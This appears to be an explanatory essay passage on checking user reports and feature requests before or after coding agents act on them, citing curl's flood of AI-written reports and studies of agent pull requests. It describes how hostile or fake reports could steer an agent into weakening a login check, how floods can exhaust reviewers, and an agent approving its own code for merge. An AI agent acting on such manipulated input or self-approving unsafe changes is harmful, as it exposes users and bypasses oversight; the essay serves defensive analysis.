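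A person can check a report before the agent reads it, check the code after the agent writes it, or do both. Joost de Valk's feedback agent for Rondo Club, a football club app, relies mainly on checking reports first. Once an administrator approves a report, Claude Code works for up to ten minutes without asking for permission, and the change can go live without anyone looking at it.

GitHub's Copilot reviews the change. If it has comments, Claude revises the code and judges whether it is now safe to merge, so the agent that wrote the code can also make the final decision about it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that AI reviewers may miss the same things as the agents they check if both use the same model.

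Early approval is quick and keeps a suspicious report away from the agent. It probably works well in a football club, where the administrator may know the person who wrote the report and can ask what happened, but it would work less well for an app with a million users. The administrator also only sees a description of the problem or request when approving it. A request such as "Let me stay logged in for longer" could lead the agent to alter one number or to remove a login check, and nobody would look at the code before Copilot did.

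A reviewer of finished code can see what would change, but by then the agent has already read the report and run commands, so the review can't undo a leaked key. It may also miss a false complaint, because a well-written fix for a fault that never existed looks like a fix for a real one. The reviewer would have to ask for proof of the fault as well as read the fix.

Reviewers also miss things. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) examined 4,022 pull requests by coding agents in July 2026. They looked only at changes to high-risk files, such as deployment settings and scripts. Two language models found at least one "security smell", a pattern that can indicate a risk, in 38.9% of the pull requests. About 82% of the smells involved outside software, such as installing a package without specifying an exact version, which often does no harm.

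The results for passwords and access keys are more serious. Sakib and colleagues report that the pull requests contained 74 genuine passwords and keys, and that human and automated review missed 81.1% of them before the code was merged. Humans had added about two thirds of the 74. The 81.1% may be somewhat too high, because the researchers' poster labels the 60 missed cases "silently removed", so somebody may have noticed a few of them without saying so. Still, a working password is easier to spot than a weakened security check with a plausible reason behind it.

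The amount of attention a change gets varies widely. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared pull requests by five coding agents and had review records for 51.2% of Copilot's but only 5.4% of Codex's. Pull requests without records may still have been reviewed. Claude Code's waited longest for a human, with a median of 12.6 hours. *SWE-chat* (2026), which studied real sessions with coding agents, found that people typically caught errors only when they actively inspected the output. In 41% of cases, the agent had written more than 99% of the code that went into the project, so someone reviewing that code can't rely on remembering how it works.

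### Exhausting the checks

Each of these checks takes time or money, which an attacker can try to use up. Xiao and colleagues' system needed about 20 minutes and $0.27 for each bug it reproduced. At that rate, checking 10,000 invented bugs would cost $2,700 and take more than 3,400 hours of computer time. The real figures would probably be higher, because a system looking for a bug that doesn't exist keeps trying until it reaches its limit. An administrator who spent two minutes on each report would need 333 hours. Writing the reports would cost the attacker about $13, plus the price of the accounts.

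A company can reduce the cost of testing by grouping reports first and testing each group once. Ten thousand versions of one complaint then need only one test, so the attacker has to invent thousands of different faults instead. Language models make that fairly easy, though. A daily limit on tests caps spending but makes genuine reports wait behind fake ones.

The best-documented flood of worthless reports written with AI hit curl, a free data-transfer program with perhaps thirty billion installations. Until January 2026, curl paid people who reported security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had tried several ways to stop the worthless reports. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after a few reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could return with a new account the next day.

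In January, curl received seven reports within sixteen hours, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. Of the 20 reports since the start of the year, some described real bugs but none described a vulnerability, and Stenberg said that "taking care of this lot took a good while". At the end of the month, curl stopped paying for reports and moved them from HackerOne, a platform for security reports, to GitHub. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, reported fewer submissions, though some AI slop had reached the new inbox too. According to *curl security moves again* (2026), the project regretted the move and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

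The drop didn't last. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate, according to *The pressure* (2026). But the reports were now detailed and mostly accurate, and many came with a working demonstration. Filtering out false reports could no longer solve the problem, because the maintainers still had to verify each claim, judge how serious it was, and often write a fix.

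Reports of real bugs can also overstate their severity. *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes 45 findings from an AI tool that searches code for vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and decided that three weren't bugs. The remaining finding had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. A coding agent that applied the fix would have made curl less secure, even with no attacker involved.

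In July the maintainers took a month off from vulnerability reports, except for customers who pay for support (*curl summer of bliss*, 2026). They came back rested, and *What the bliss taught us* (2026) reports virtually no downsides for them, though Stenberg couldn't yet tell whether attackers had gained from the break. In mid-September, a researcher reported one of curl's worst flaws in a long time and included a complete demonstration. The team confirmed the flaw within hours. If the report had arrived on 1 July, it would have waited until 3 August.

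curl kept receiving large numbers of reports, so in late October it let anyone help assess the less serious ones. Its disclosure policy now allows people to post these flaws publicly on GitHub, where attackers can also read them, sometimes before a fix is available.

A flood of reports led curl, a careful project, to stop reading security reports for a month. Nobody seems to have sent them to delay a particular fix, but the case shows that a flood could delay one. The reports didn't have to be false, so an attacker who wanted to keep a bug from being fixed could run an AI scanner on the target's code and submit every minor flaw it found.

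### Why feature requests are harder to check

Rondo Club's feedback form asks people who report a bug for the steps to reproduce it, what they expected and what happened instead. People who request a feature have to describe it and explain what they would use it for. An agent can check a bug report by trying the steps, but it can't test whether someone wants a feature. It can confirm that the feature is missing, but that is true of almost every feature request, sincere or not.

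Brex avoids the problem by having its agents reject new features. A company that wants ideas from users can measure demand among known customers. It should choose whom to ask, because an attacker can easily cast many votes on a page where anyone can vote.

Suppose the photo app has 50,000 paying customers and an attacker controls 81 of those accounts. On an open voting page, 81 votes might be enough to put "remove login codes" first. If the company instead surveys 400 random customers, it will reach 0.65 of the attacker's accounts on average. Even if only one in ten real customers answers and the attacker always does, fewer than 2% of the replies will be fake on average. Forty replies are too few to rank two popular ideas, since the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, but enough to show that most customers aren't asking for the change.

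The company could also offer a random group of customers the option to have the app remember their device for 30 days, and count how many turn it on. This would show how many people share the wish of Mira, who was tired of entering codes on her tablet, and the company wouldn't have to remove the codes for everybody.

Neither method shows whether a change is safe. Most customers might be happy to lose the codes, but removing them would still make accounts easier to break into. Measuring demand among customers also leaves out people who never signed up because a feature was missing. Their requests may be the most commercially valuable, but the company has no records to check them against.
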